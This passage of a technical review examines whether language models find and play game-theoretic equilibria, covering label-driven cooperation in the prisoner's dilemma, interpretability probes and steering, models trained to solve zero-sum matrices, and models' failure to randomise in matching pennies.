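Some of the paper's captions appear to be swapped, and this table corrects them. In the results captioned as a change of names only, several models cooperated in every round and earned 96 points, or 6 per round, which is possible only with the stag hunt payoffs. The paper concludes that new names make simple opponents harder to understand, but with the captions corrected, new names alone make little difference to most models in this game.

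Georgousis and colleagues praise Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Llama 3.3 for moving from defection to cooperation when the payoffs changed. But these models cooperated with copies of themselves both before and after the change. They soon defected against a program that always defects, so their cooperation wasn't unconditional. Cooperating first and then copying the other player would explain both results, and that strategy doesn't require any attention to the payoffs.

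Claude Sonnet 4 in its reasoning mode is a better example of a model that followed the payoffs. In the dilemma, it never cooperated under the usual names and hardly ever did under the new ones, but it usually cooperated in the stag hunt. It cooperated more often there when the actions were named "Stag" and "Hare", which may be an effect of the names or chance. The paper counts this model among the less stable ones, partly because it earned only 32 points in the dilemma, where cooperative pairs earned 64. Defection and cooperation are both defensible in the dilemma. Defection is the equilibrium of a single round, but the prompts described a repeated game of unstated length, in which cooperation can be sensible.

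The paper's measure of how quickly a model understands its opponent has a similar problem. The measure is the first round after which the model earns at least as much as its opponent in 90 percent of the remaining rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who always defects never earns less than its opponent, so it gets a perfect score even if it doesn't understand its opponent at all.

### Cooperation that depends on the word "Cooperate"

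*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) studied the same kind of steady cooperation and found that much of it depends on the words in the prompt. The study used four open models from 2024, all far weaker than today's best: Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion and 72 billion.

Copies of each model played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player. The prompt named the game and stated that mutual defection was the Nash equilibrium. The researchers measured the Euclidean distance between both players' action frequencies and the equilibrium. A score of 0 means both players always defected, and a score of 2 means both always cooperated.

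| Prompt | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0.04 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Think step by step | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Reason privately if you wish | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 1.34 |

When the three larger models had to answer immediately, they cooperated in every round of every run. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of this cooperation, though results for the two Qwen models varied widely between runs. The private-reasoning prompt had less effect, and its results were also erratic.

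The cooperation may not be a mistake, because the prompt asked each model to maximise its total over many rounds, and 50 rounds of mutual cooperation earn each player 150 points, compared with 50 for mutual defection. The larger models also stopped cooperating when they played against the 8B model, which defected. To test whether the payoffs caused the cooperation, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed the prompt one step at a time. The table shows how often the first player cooperated when answering immediately.

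| Version of the prompt | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without the statement about equilibrium | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Also without the game's name | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Also with every payoff doubled and raised by 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| With "Circle" and "Square" as the actions | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

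The larger models kept cooperating when the game was presented without its name and usual numbers. They stopped cooperating consistently only when the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" were also removed. That change would not have affected a strategy based on the payoffs, so much of the cooperation must have depended on the words. With neutral labels, the models chose each action roughly half the time, as a player with no idea what to do might, rather than switching to the equilibrium.

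In the original game, the 8B model appeared to be the only one of the four that found the equilibrium. But its cooperation rate rose from 2 percent to 100 percent when the prompt omitted the game's name and rescaled the payoffs, neither of which affects the equilibrium. Its apparently correct play seems to have depended on recognising a famous game.

### Reading a decision layer by layer

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then looked inside the models for the source of the cooperation. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every position in the text. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's numbers into probabilities for the next word. A technique called the logit lens applies this conversion after each layer to show which word the model would favour if processing stopped there. The researchers used it to compare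 only the two action words.

In the 8B model, the first 24 of 32 layers favoured "Defect". The probability of "Cooperate" then jumped to 0.95 near the end, but the final layer cut it to 0.39, so the model still leaned towards defecting. In the 70B model, the probability of "Cooperate" also jumped late, to 0.97, but the final layers reduced it only to 0.82. Qwen 72B strongly favoured "Defect" in its middle layers, then its probability of "Cooperate" jumped to 0.97 and ended at 0.59. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that all three models compute a push towards cooperation, called an "override", and that the size of the final correction determines how each model plays.

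The final values match the models' immediate answers in the original game. The model that ended below one half defected, and the two that ended above it cooperated. The paper claims that the final values match step-by-step play instead, but its own results contradict this. It describes the 70B model's distance of 0.00 as full cooperation, when 0.00 on this scale means full defection. The 70B model therefore defected most reliably when it reasoned, even though it had the strongest final lean towards cooperation.

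The readout also doesn't explain the 8B model's change of behaviour. The layer-by-layer pattern was almost the same in all four versions that used the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", ending between 0.36 and 0.39, while the model's cooperation ranged from 2 to 100 percent. Part of the mismatch may come from formatting, because the internal measurements left out the chat format that the models used when playing. The readouts do support the importance of the words, since the late surge appeared in all four of those versions and disappeared with "Circle" and "Square".

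In an earlier version of the measurements, the researchers examined the 8B model before it was trained to follow instructions and found an even stronger surge, with no correction afterwards. This is evidence against the explanation that the surge comes from developers training chat models to be agreeable. The researchers suggest that it comes from the mostly cooperative tone of human writing, though they didn't test this.

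### Changing the decision from inside

The researchers also tried to control the 8B model's choice directly. They compared its internal numbers on contrasting prompts and took the average difference at layer 22, which gave a direction in the space of those numbers. Let *h* be the model's list of numbers at the final position and *v* the direction, scaled to length 1. They replaced *h* with

*h* + (*c* − *h*·*v*)*v*,

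which sets the amount of *h* that lies along *v* to a chosen value *c* and leaves everything else alone. As *c* rose from −30 to 30 in 20 steps, the probability of "Cooperate" rose at every step, from 0.00 to 0.93, and the model continued to write fluently.

This shows that a small change at one layer can determine the decision, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally decides this way. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated the extraction on three new sets of prompts, the resulting directions nearly matched one another but were almost perpendicular to the original. Setting *c* to 30 along these new directions never raised the probability of "Cooperate" above 0.51. The researchers argue that this makes the original direction special, but it also means that their method doesn't reliably find it.

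The tests with three random directions raise a further doubt. One changed the probability of "Cooperate" from 0.86 at one extreme to 0.04 at the other, almost as large a change as the chosen direction produced. Another changed it from 0.79 to 0.11. Both changes ran opposite to the chosen direction's, but the sign of a random direction is arbitrary. The chosen direction may still be unusual in producing a smooth response. The paper gives only the two extremes for the random directions, so readers can't tell whether their responses were also smooth.

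### 48 games with neutral labels

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested whether the word "Cooperate" was hiding language models' ability to find equilibria. They used 48 random 2×2 games whose actions were always called "Circle" and "Square", and counted a result as close to equilibrium if its distance from equilibrium was at most about 0.1.

| Model | Close to equilibrium, sampled answers | Close to equilibrium, always the likeliest answer |
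|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B | 42% | 54% |
| Qwen 32B | 17% | 27% |
| Llama 8B | 8% | 46% |
| Llama 70B | 0% | 4% |

Six of the games were social dilemmas, in which the equilibrium is worse for both players than another outcome. The three larger models cooperated in 0 to 39 percent of rounds in these unfamiliar games, although they had cooperated in every round of the famous dilemma. The 8B model cooperated 95 percent of the time in one of the six and almost never in most of the others.

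In the paper's results for individual games, Qwen 72B with sampled answers was close to equilibrium in all six of the other games where each player has an action that is always better. It was close in seven of the 12 games where only one player has such an action and the other must anticipate it, six of the 12 with two pure equilibria, and none of the 12 where the only equilibrium is mixed.

Its three worst results among the games where one player must anticipate the other suggest a rule of thumb. This is one of them:

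| | Column's first action | Column's second action |
|---|---|---|
| Row's first action | 0, 8 | 4, 9 |
| Row's second action | 8, 2 | 3, 3 |

Column always gets more from its second action. Row should expect this and choose its first action, which then earns 4 instead of 3. But Row's payoffs total 4 for the first action and 11 for the second, so the Naive rule from the experiments on random matrices picks the second. All four models played far from equilibrium in this game, at average distances of 0.79 to 1.27. The Naive rule also gives the wrong answer in Qwen 72B's other two worst games of this kind. But the rule doesn't fully explain the model's play, because Qwen 72B found the equilibrium in two further games where the rule fails.

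The percentages probably understate the models' ability somewhat, because the standard is strict. In a game with a pure equilibrium, a single player who departs from it in four of the 50 rounds produces a distance of 0.11. In a game where both players should mix evenly, two perfect randomisers would score 0.1 or less in only about 37 percent of runs, because 50 random choices rarely split evenly. According to the paper, no model came near equilibrium in the mixed games, but Qwen 72B averaged 0.11 and 0.12 in two of them, about as close as perfect randomisers would typically get. A model can also match the equilibrium frequencies without randomising. In a matching game where one player wants the two choices to agree and the other wants them to differ, two copies of Llama 70B, set to always give their most likely answer, alternated between the choices in step. Their frequencies matched the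 equilibrium exactly, but one copy won all 50 rounds.

### Stories, structures and newer models

Action labels are a small part of how a prompt describes a game. Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari examined the effect of whole stories in a 2024 study of game structure and context. According to Georgousis and colleagues, they found that weaker models respond to superficial cues in the story instead of the game's incentives, which fits the results for single words.

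There are also many more kinds of 2×2 game than the few famous ones. If each player strictly ranks the four outcomes, there are 24 × 24 = 576 possible tables. Swapping the rows or the columns doesn't change the game, which leaves 144 distinct games. *TMGBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Haochuan Wang and colleagues, covers all 144. The prisoner's dilemma is just one of them, so a model could play every famous 2×2 game correctly from memory and still fail on most of the rest.

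The newest model in these two experiments is Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, so the failure rates shouldn't be applied to the leading models of late 2026. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also changed the labels of the prisoner's dilemma only for models that had to answer immediately, so they didn't test reasoning where it might help most. Step-by-step reasoning had removed most of the cooperation in the original version. A stronger test would give current models time to reason about neutral games whose payoffs differ from game to game, and would include games where the Naive rule gives the wrong answer.

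## Can language models work out the equilibrium of an anonymous payoff matrix?

A language model could do badly in the 48 random games generated by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos because it can't work out the equilibrium, or because it works out the right probabilities but doesn't follow them over 50 rounds. Nie and colleagues tested only whether a model can work out the equilibrium. They gave a language model a payoff table without a story or a name, and asked it to state the probabilities each player should use.

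### An untrained model and two simple rules

The model was Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that is small by current standards, with 9 billion parameters. Each game was a square zero-sum matrix of random whole numbers from −9 to 9. The model had to reply with two lists of probabilities, one for Row and one for Column, in a fixed machine-readable format.

Nie and colleagues counted a game as solved if the answer's scaled exploitability was below 0.10. On the scale described in the first section, this threshold is fairly generous, because the two regrets can add up to almost 3.6 points when payoffs run from −9 to 9. The model also got four attempts at each game, and only the best one counted.

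Even so, it solved 34 percent of 2×2 games, 18 percent of 3×3 games and 2 percent of 5×5 games, and none of the 5×5 games on the first attempt. The rule of thumb from the first section, choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad, solved 72, 74 and 28 percent at the same sizes with a single answer. Mixing all actions evenly solved 18, 4 and 4 percent.

Putting three solved examples in the prompt made the model worse. Its success rate fell from 34 to 10 percent in 2×2 games and from 18 to 2 percent in 3×3 games, which is worse than choosing every action with equal probability. With 50 games of each size, the fall in 2×2 games is too large to be chance. Nie and colleagues suggest that the model treated the examples as templates for new games instead of working out a method from them.

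They report that the same model plays textbook games perfectly, and conclude that it recalls the solutions. That is probably right, but many textbook games are also easier to solve. They have a pure equilibrium that a player can find by comparing a few cells, whereas a random zero-sum matrix often requires working out exact probabilities. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of games told as stories, models that were better at classifying the type of game were also better at identifying its equilibrium. That link could come from recall or from a general grasp of games.

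The answer format is another problem. Nie and colleagues also tried Qwen3-32B, a larger model, and only 8 percent of its replies followed the format. They don't treat its success rate of about 1 percent as a measure of its reasoning. A format that allows only the final probabilities also leaves no room for written working, which most people would need to solve a 5×5 game.

### Imitating a solver or earning a reward

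Nie and colleagues then trained the 9B model on 2×2 and 3×3 games in two ways. Both methods used newly generated matrices at every step and adjusted a number of weights equal to less than 1 percent of the model's total.

The first method was imitation. A program solved each game exactly, and the model learned to reproduce the answer. In a zero-sum game, this is a linear programming problem. To find Row's mix, the program chooses probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … that make *v* as large as possible, on the condition that Row averages at least *v* against every column:

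*p*₁*A*₁ⱼ + *p*₂*A*₂ⱼ + … ≥ *v* for every column *j*,

where *A*ᵢⱼ is Row's payoff in row *i* and column *j*. The largest possible *v* is the value of the game.

The second method, VERGE, trains the model without showing it an equilibrium. The model proposes eight answers to each game, and each answer earns a reward of 1 minus its scaled exploitability. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

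Nie and colleagues prove that a model learns nothing from the obvious way of training it against itself. The model's answer contains a strategy for each player. Suppose the training algorithm scores every answer twice, once as Row, for a reward of *r*, and once as Column, for −*r*, and compares all the scores in one group. The scores average zero, so the first changes the answer's probability by an amount proportional to *r*, and the second cancels that change. Self-play with separate networks for the two players, like Condorelli and Furlan's, doesn't have this problem.

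The table shows the percentage of games solved. The figures for the trained models are averages over three training runs.

| | 2×2 | 3×3 | 4×4 | 5×5 | 6×6 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, best of four | 34 | 18 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Least-bad worst outcome, one answer | 72 | 74 | 38 | 28 | 28 | 10 |
| Imitation, best of four | 100 | 97 | 78 | 61 | 50 | 32 |
| Imitation, first answer | 100 | 84 | 49 | 33 | 23 | 12 |
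| Reward, best of four | 85 | 66 | 50 | 37 | 29 | 18 |
| Reward, first answer | 77 | 50 | 31 | 21 | 11 | 7 |

Both methods helped the model with games larger than any it had trained on. There are about 320 billion possible 3×3 matrices of this kind, so it can't have memorised many of the answers. Imitation also worked on a different model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which solved 61 percent of 5×5 games and 18 percent of 7×7 games. The reward method was much less reliable, with its three runs solving 58, 40 and 14 percent of 5×5 games.

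The models' results are less impressive when only their first answers count, which is the fair comparison because the rule of thumb gets only one answer. The imitation-trained model is clearly better than the rule in 2×2 games, but only slightly better in 5×5 and 7×7 games and slightly worse in 6×6 games. The reward-trained model beats the rule only in 2×2 games. Picking the best of four answers is legitimate, since a short program can compute the exploitability of each from the matrix, but anyone who can run that program could run a solver instead.

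Nie and colleagues also tested whether the trained model treats equivalent games alike. Reordering the rows and columns changed its average reward by 0.02 to 0.05, and shifting or rescaling the payoffs changed it by 0.03 to 0.04. They take this as a sign of genuine algorithmic behaviour. The changes are small, though not negligible beside a threshold of 0.10. More importantly, the least-bad rule would pass these tests perfectly, because its choice doesn't depend on the order of the actions or the scale of the payoffs. The model's 100 percent success rate in 2×2 games is better evidence against a simple rule, because the least-bad rule fails in more than a quarter of those games.

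### A smooth score and a jumping answer

Nie and colleagues expected the reward method to cope better with unfamiliar payoffs, for a mathematical reason. Duan and colleagues had used a similar argument about learnability. The sum of the two players' regrets is

*E*(*A*, *p*, *q*) = maxᵢ (*Aq*)ᵢ − minⱼ (*pA*)ⱼ,

where *p* and *q* are the players' mixes. The first term is the most that Row could average against *q*, and the second is the least to which Column could hold Row's average against *p*. Row's actual payoff appears in both regrets with opposite signs, so it cancels.

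Now suppose that every payoff changes by at most *δ* while *p* and *q* stay the same:

1. (*Aq*)ᵢ is a weighted average of the payoffs in row *i*. The weights are probabilities that add up to 1, so the average changes by at most *δ*.
2. If no row's average changes by more than *δ*, the highest of them can't either.
3. The same argument applies to the columns, so the second term also changes by at most *δ*.
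4. *E* therefore changes by at most 2*δ*, whatever the size of the matrix.

A solver's answer has no such limit. Matching pennies, with its payoffs multiplied by a small number *ε*, is an example:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | *ε* | −*ε* |
| Tails | −*ε* | *ε* |

For any positive *ε*, the only equilibrium has both players choosing Heads half the time. When *ε* is zero, every payoff is zero and any pair of strategies is an equilibrium. Many solvers then return a pure strategy, so a tiny change in the payoffs moves their answer from half Heads to all Heads. The regrets, however, change smoothly. If both players always choose Heads, their regrets add up to 2*ε*, which shrinks to zero as *ε* does.

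This example matters little for the actual training. The reward divides the regrets by the payoff range, so always choosing Heads scores 0.5 however small *ε* is. Duan and colleagues' example of two almost equal actions is more relevant, because its equilibrium jumps even though the payoff range hardly changes.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a trained model will do well in new games. It compares the same two strategies in two similar games, but a model gives a new answer for each matrix, and the theorem doesn't limit how much that answer changes or how bad it can be. Nor does it cover going from small matrices to larger ones.

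The experiments didn't confirm the expected advantage of reward training over imitation. Nie and colleagues replaced the whole-number payoffs with payoffs drawn from a normal distribution. In a first test with one training run and 30 games, the reward-trained model solved 83 percent of 8×8 games and the imitation-trained model solved 50 percent. With three runs and 100 games, the imitation-trained model did better, averaging 49 percent to the reward-trained model's 36 percent. It also did better in 10×10 games, averaging 44 percent to 28 percent.

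Mixing evenly over all actions solved 47 percent of the 10×10 games in the 30-game test. The reward-trained model solved 60 percent in that test, but neither method's three-run average reached 47 percent. Even mixing solved 93 percent of games at 15×15 and all of them at 20×20. In a large random matrix, high and low payoffs largely cancel out when the opponent mixes evenly, so every action earns about the same and there is little to gain by switching. The score also divides regrets by the payoff range, which widens as a matrix contains more draws from a normal distribution. A rough calculation puts the average score of even mixing at 0.13 for 5×5 games, 0.10 for 10×10 and 0.07 for 20×20, so the average falls below the threshold as games grow. When payoffs are whole numbers from −9 to 9, the range can't keep widening, and even mixing still scores about 0.13 at 20×20. Success in large random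 games with normally distributed payoffs is therefore poor evidence of reasoning.

### A small game inside a large one

Both trained models almost always fail in 12×12 games with whole-number payoffs. Nie and colleagues describe a sharp drop near this size, but their results for the model trained by imitation look more like a steady decline. Its success rate is 61 percent at 5×5, 32 percent at 7×7, between 10 and 16 percent at 8×8, 7 percent at 10×10 and at most a few percent at 12×12.

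Prompt length alone isn't the cause. When 3×3 prompts were padded with irrelevant text to the length of a 12×12 prompt, the success rate was still 83 percent.

For the second test, they hid a 3×3 game inside a larger matrix by adding actions that no sensible player would use. The same thing can be done on a smaller scale with the worked game from the first section:

| | First column | Second column | Added column |
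|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 3 | −1 | 5 |
| Second row | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| Added row | −4 | −3 | −5 |

The added row gives Row a lower payoff than either original row in every column, so it is *dominated* and Row should never play it. The added column appeals to Column only because of the −5 in the bottom corner. Once Column realises that Row won't play the added row, the added column is worse for Column than either original column. That leaves the original game, in which Row plays the first row with probability 3/7 and Column plays the first column with probability 2/7.

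In another version, Nie and colleagues surrounded the 3×3 game with random payoffs instead. The table shows the percentage of 12×12 games solved, taking the best of four answers from one training run of each kind.

| | Untrained | Imitation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random 12×12 game | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 3×3 game among dominated actions | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| 3×3 game among random payoffs | 0 | 6 | 2 |

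Over three runs, imitation averaged 95 percent with dominated actions at 12×12 and 97 percent at 20×20. The trained models can therefore read a large matrix and return a list of the right length, even though they had never trained on a matrix larger than 3×3.

The models may have found a familiar 3×3 block, solved it and ignored everything else. This shortcut would succeed when the other actions are dominated and fail when their payoffs are random, because random payoffs change the equilibrium of the whole game. The models showed this pattern, so the random version does not rule out the shortcut, contrary to Nie and colleagues' argument. In the random version, the block was always in the top-left corner. If it was also there in the dominated version, the models may have concentrated on that corner. Shuffling the rows and columns would help to test this.

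Even if the models looked at the whole matrix, the dominated actions were easy to spot. Every added row contained only numbers lower than any in the original game, and the added columns had only higher numbers in the original rows. A model could learn to discard such rows and columns without working out what the other player would do. A harder test would add actions whose payoffs overlap with the rest, so that only a cell-by-cell comparison shows they are worse.

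Further experiments showed that training can affect the format of answers and their correctness differently. Training on 3×3 to 5×5 games raised success at 7×7 from 32 to 62 percent, but the share of valid answers at 12×12 fell from 99 percent to zero. Training the model to write out intermediate steps, on 2×2 to 5×5 games, brought that share back to 93 percent. The model solved only 4 percent of those 12×12 games, so most of its valid answers gave the wrong probabilities.

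Larger games take more calculation, which probably explains much of this. At equilibrium, both players mix the same number of actions unless some payoffs tie. A player who tried every pair of equal-sized action sets would check 5 pairs in a 2×2 game, 19 in a 3×3 game, 251 in a 5×5 game and about 2.7 million in a 12×12 game. Linear programming avoids checking them all, but it still takes many exact steps, and a model that answers immediately has only a fixed number of layers to do them in.

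### Newer models that can write out their working

Nie and colleagues did not test any leading models, and the small models they trained mostly answered without writing out their reasoning. The low success rates of these small models are therefore weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do.

The closest evidence on newer models comes from *Do Language Models Mix?*, which gave models an unnamed 2×2 game with neutral letters for the actions. In one version, the payoffs in dollars were:

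| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 400, 100 | 100, 200 |
| Bottom | 100, 200 | 200, 100 |

Row should play Top half the time, since that makes Left and Right equally good for Column. Column should play Left a quarter of the time, which gives Row an average of 175 from either action. The prompt didn't mention equilibrium, but it did ask the models to think step by step. Joshua Foster, who ran the experiment, read a random sample of the replies. The models calculated the equilibrium mix in all 16 replies from Gemma 4 31B, all 12 from Qwen3.8 27B and all 20 from Claude Haiku 5.5 in Column's role, but then argued for a single action.

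None of these three is its developer's strongest model, yet they reliably succeeded at the task the 9B model failed in two thirds of its 2×2 games. The models and the prompts both differ, so the experiments don't show how much of the improvement comes from writing out the working. Foster's game is also a variant of one from a well-known 2001 experiment with human players, and he varied only a few of its payoffs. A large set of new matrices would be a stronger test.

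Weaker evidence from two other sources supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) includes a proof in which Grok, xAI's model, correctly solves a zero-sum game with rows (5, 6) and (7, 4). In the solution, Row plays the first row with probability 3/4, Column mixes evenly, and the value is 5.5. In the blog post *Game-theoretic reasoning scales in general and with test-time compute*, weyxie tested three Anthropic models on invented games based on poker. With reasoning on, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 came close to equilibrium, while Haiku 4.5 did poorly. All three did poorly without reasoning. The post gives no figures, so its results are only suggestive.

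Results for larger matrices would be more informative, because the 2×2 calculation is short and common in textbooks. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) uses generated games with up to ten actions and includes two leading commercial models, but it measures how well copies of a model coordinate on a good joint outcome, not whether they can calculate an equilibrium. In the solved card games of Shadarevian and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra chose an action with no regret against equilibrium play 99 percent of the time. These games are harder than a matrix in many ways, but a player can choose such actions without knowing the equilibrium probabilities.

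A model that can run code should be able to solve a zero-sum matrix easily. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares seven solvers on random 6×6 zero-sum games, focusing mainly on speed, accuracy and the occasional matrix that a particular solver can't handle. A model with such a tool only has to recognise the problem, copy the numbers correctly and call the solver. Its success would show that it can pick the right method, which is useful in practice but different from doing the calculation itself. None of these studies compares the same models on the same new matrices with and without code.

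General-sum games are much harder, even for computers. No known algorithm quickly finds an exact equilibrium in every large two-player game, so researchers look for fast algorithms that guarantee an approximate one. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex played a central role in finding a better algorithm of this kind and proving its guarantee. The research team says the proof was already too complex for them to handle reliably without such agents. A system that can do this almost certainly understands what an equilibrium is, and with code it should have little trouble solving a 12×12 zero-sum game.

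## Can language models randomise when the equilibrium requires it?

In matching pennies, a player who knows that Heads and Tails should each have probability 1/2 still has to choose between them unpredictably. *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (Silva, 2024) found that Mistral v0.3, a small open model, correctly described this equilibrium but chose Heads in 78 percent of 1,000 games. When the prompt told it to play the equilibrium, it chose Heads in 82 percent.

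Letting the model write code solved this problem, because the code called a random-number generator. Silva then changed one payoff, so that the model's opponent would win 7 points instead of 1 when both chose Heads. The model should now choose Heads with probability 1/5, but the code it wrote still used 1/2. Randomising therefore takes two steps, choosing the right probabilities and acting on them, and a model can fail at either. Foster tests the two steps separately in *Do Language Models Mix?*.

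### Why Row's prize should change only Column's play

Foster used asymmetric matching pennies, in which Row wants to match Column and Column wants to avoid a match. The previous section gave one version of it. In general, *u* is a base prize and *k* multiplies Row's prize for matching on Top and Left:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | *ku*, *u* | *u*, 2*u* |
| Bottom | *u*, 2*u* | 2*u*, *u* |

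Let *p* be the probability that Row plays Top. Column averages *pu* + 2(1 − *p*)*u* = (2 − *p*)*u* from Left and 2*pu* + (1 − *p*)*u* = (1 + *p*)*u* from Right. The two averages are equal when *p* = 1/2. The multiplier *k* doesn't appear because it isn't part of Column's payoffs.

Let *q* be the probability that Column plays Left. Row averages *qku* + (1 − *q*)*u* from Top and *qu* + 2(1 − *q*)*u* = (2 − *q*)*u* from Bottom. These are equal when *qk* = 1, so Column plays Left with probability 1/*k*.

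Raising *k* from 2 to 8 therefore leaves Row's equilibrium probabilities at 1/2 and cuts Column's probability of Left from 1/2 to 1/8. Each player's equilibrium mix depends on the other's payoffs, so a player who considers only its own payoffs will get the mix wrong in either role.

People do get it wrong. In a 2001 experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, 96 percent of Row players chose Top when they played the *k* = 8 version once. *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* (2023) reports that in earlier studies with repeated play, Row players chose the action with the big prize only about 60 percent of the time. In its own experiment, students in Beijing played the same game for 50 rounds, and Row's average was within three percentage points of one half. The paper suggests a cultural explanation, but it had no comparison group from another country. Players'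 bias towards their own big prize clearly depends on the setting and seems strongest in a single round.

### How six language models played

Foster tested three open models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three from leading AI companies (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The results may not hold for those companies' best models, which are larger and more expensive than the ones tested.

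Each model played both roles with *k* at 2, 4 and 8 and base prizes of $10, $100 and $1,000. The prompt described a one-time decision against "another participant". Every prompt had 12 versions, which combined three pairs of letters, two ways of assigning the letters to the actions, and two orders of listing them. Each reply came from a new conversation. The open models gave 40 replies to each version, and the others gave 10.

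The table shows the results when the models reasoned before answering and had no randomising tool.

| | Row plays Top, *k* = 4 | Row plays Top, *k* = 8 | Column plays Left, *k* = 4 | Column plays Left, *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.6% | 95.0% | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.8% | 97.5% | 33.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.9% | 98.9% | 0% | 0% |
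| Gemma 4 31B | 99.8% | 99.7% | 16.2% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 97.2% | 96.9% | 47.4% | 46.9% |

When playing Row with *k* = 8, the models chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies, much like Goeree and Holt's subjects. Every share in the table differs from equilibrium by more than chance would explain, though Haiku and Gemma come fairly close to it when playing Column.

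Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, reasoning didn't help here. When Qwen3.8 and Nemotron had to answer immediately, they chose Top in 65 and 55 percent of replies at *k* = 8. With reasoning, both figures rose above 96 percent.

At *k* = 2, both players should mix evenly, but the models playing Row nearly always chose the action listed first in the prompt. Gemma did so in all 1,440 of its Row replies, and the other models did so at least 96 percent of the time. Every model's overall share was still close to one half because each action came first in half the prompts. An opponent who had seen the prompt could have predicted nearly every choice. Nemotron's Column figures in the table have the same cause, since it chose the first-listed action in 95.5 percent of its Column replies.

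### From the right equilibrium to a single action

Gemma, Qwen3.8 and Haiku often calculated the equilibrium and then argued for one action. In some Column replies, the models calculated that Right should have the larger probability and therefore chose Right. In other Column replies, they concluded that both actions gave Column the same payoff, and chose Left because it gave the two players a higher total. As Row, Qwen3.8 usually assumed that Left and Right were equally likely, which makes Top the better choice whenever *k* is above 2. In one reply, Gemma wrote that it would be flipping a coin at equilibrium, then added, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

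Gemini reasoned differently in the two roles. As Row, it usually judged that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicted that Row would choose Top for the big prize, and so it chose Right. Its Row choices match the Naive rule from the payoff-matrix experiments, and its Column choices match L2, the best response to that rule. If Gemini as Row had expected Column to reason as Gemini does in that role, it would have chosen Bottom.

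The game may also have been familiar to Gemini. In the $100 version with *k* = 4, 42 percent of its Row replies mentioned Goeree or Holt. Gemini chose Top much less often than the other models in this setting, but Foster didn't test whether this was because it recognised the experiment.

In a single round, Top is Row's better action whenever Column plays Left with probability above 1/*k*, and at *k* = 8 four of the six models played Left more often than that as Column. But if Row predictably chooses Top, Column can always play Right and earn 2*u* instead of the equilibrium average of 1.5*u*. At *k* = 8 with a base prize of $100, Row then gets $100 instead of an average of $187.50. Many users may rely on the same model to set prices or plan audits, and an opponent could learn the model's tendencies from one user's decisions and exploit them against another.

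### Following stated probabilities

To isolate the second step, Foster removed the opponent and the prizes. He told the model to choose one letter with a given probability, from 1/100 to 99/100, and the other letter the rest of the time. With reasoning on, Gemma, Qwen3.8, Haiku and Gemini always chose the more likely letter when the probabilities were unequal. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840.

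Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, had found the same pattern in eight models. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with probability 45 percent, it did so in 2 of 100 replies. Replies were almost never "1" when the requested probability was below 50 percent, and almost always "1" when it was above. When the odds were equal, the models favoured certain words, and Gemini chose "sun" far more often than "moon". But Gemini never chose "sun" when the prompt set its probability at 49 percent.

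Yang and Zhang then tested the models on a version of matching pennies in which Heads had higher stakes than Tails. The models could work out the right mix, but again didn't play it. When the researchers turned a nearly identical game into a story about a start-up and a dominant rival, the models were less likely to consider mixing. They tried to outguess the rival instead, and their choices became erratic.

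Larger models don't appear to be much better at randomising. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked Gemini models to act as a security patrol and inspect one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability. An attacker who knows the patrol's habits would attack the server it inspects least. This strategy succeeds 75 percent of the time against a perfectly random patrol, but would succeed 99.9 percent of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the model almost never inspected one of the servers.

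*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 448 tasks that required random samples, with reasoning turned off. GPT-5.4 passed about 15 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 5 percent, while Qwen3.5-2B, a far smaller model, passed 18 percent. No model passed more than 40 percent. All these models are older than the best ones of late 2026, but the results don't suggest that size alone solves the problem.

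### Why a random process gives predictable answers

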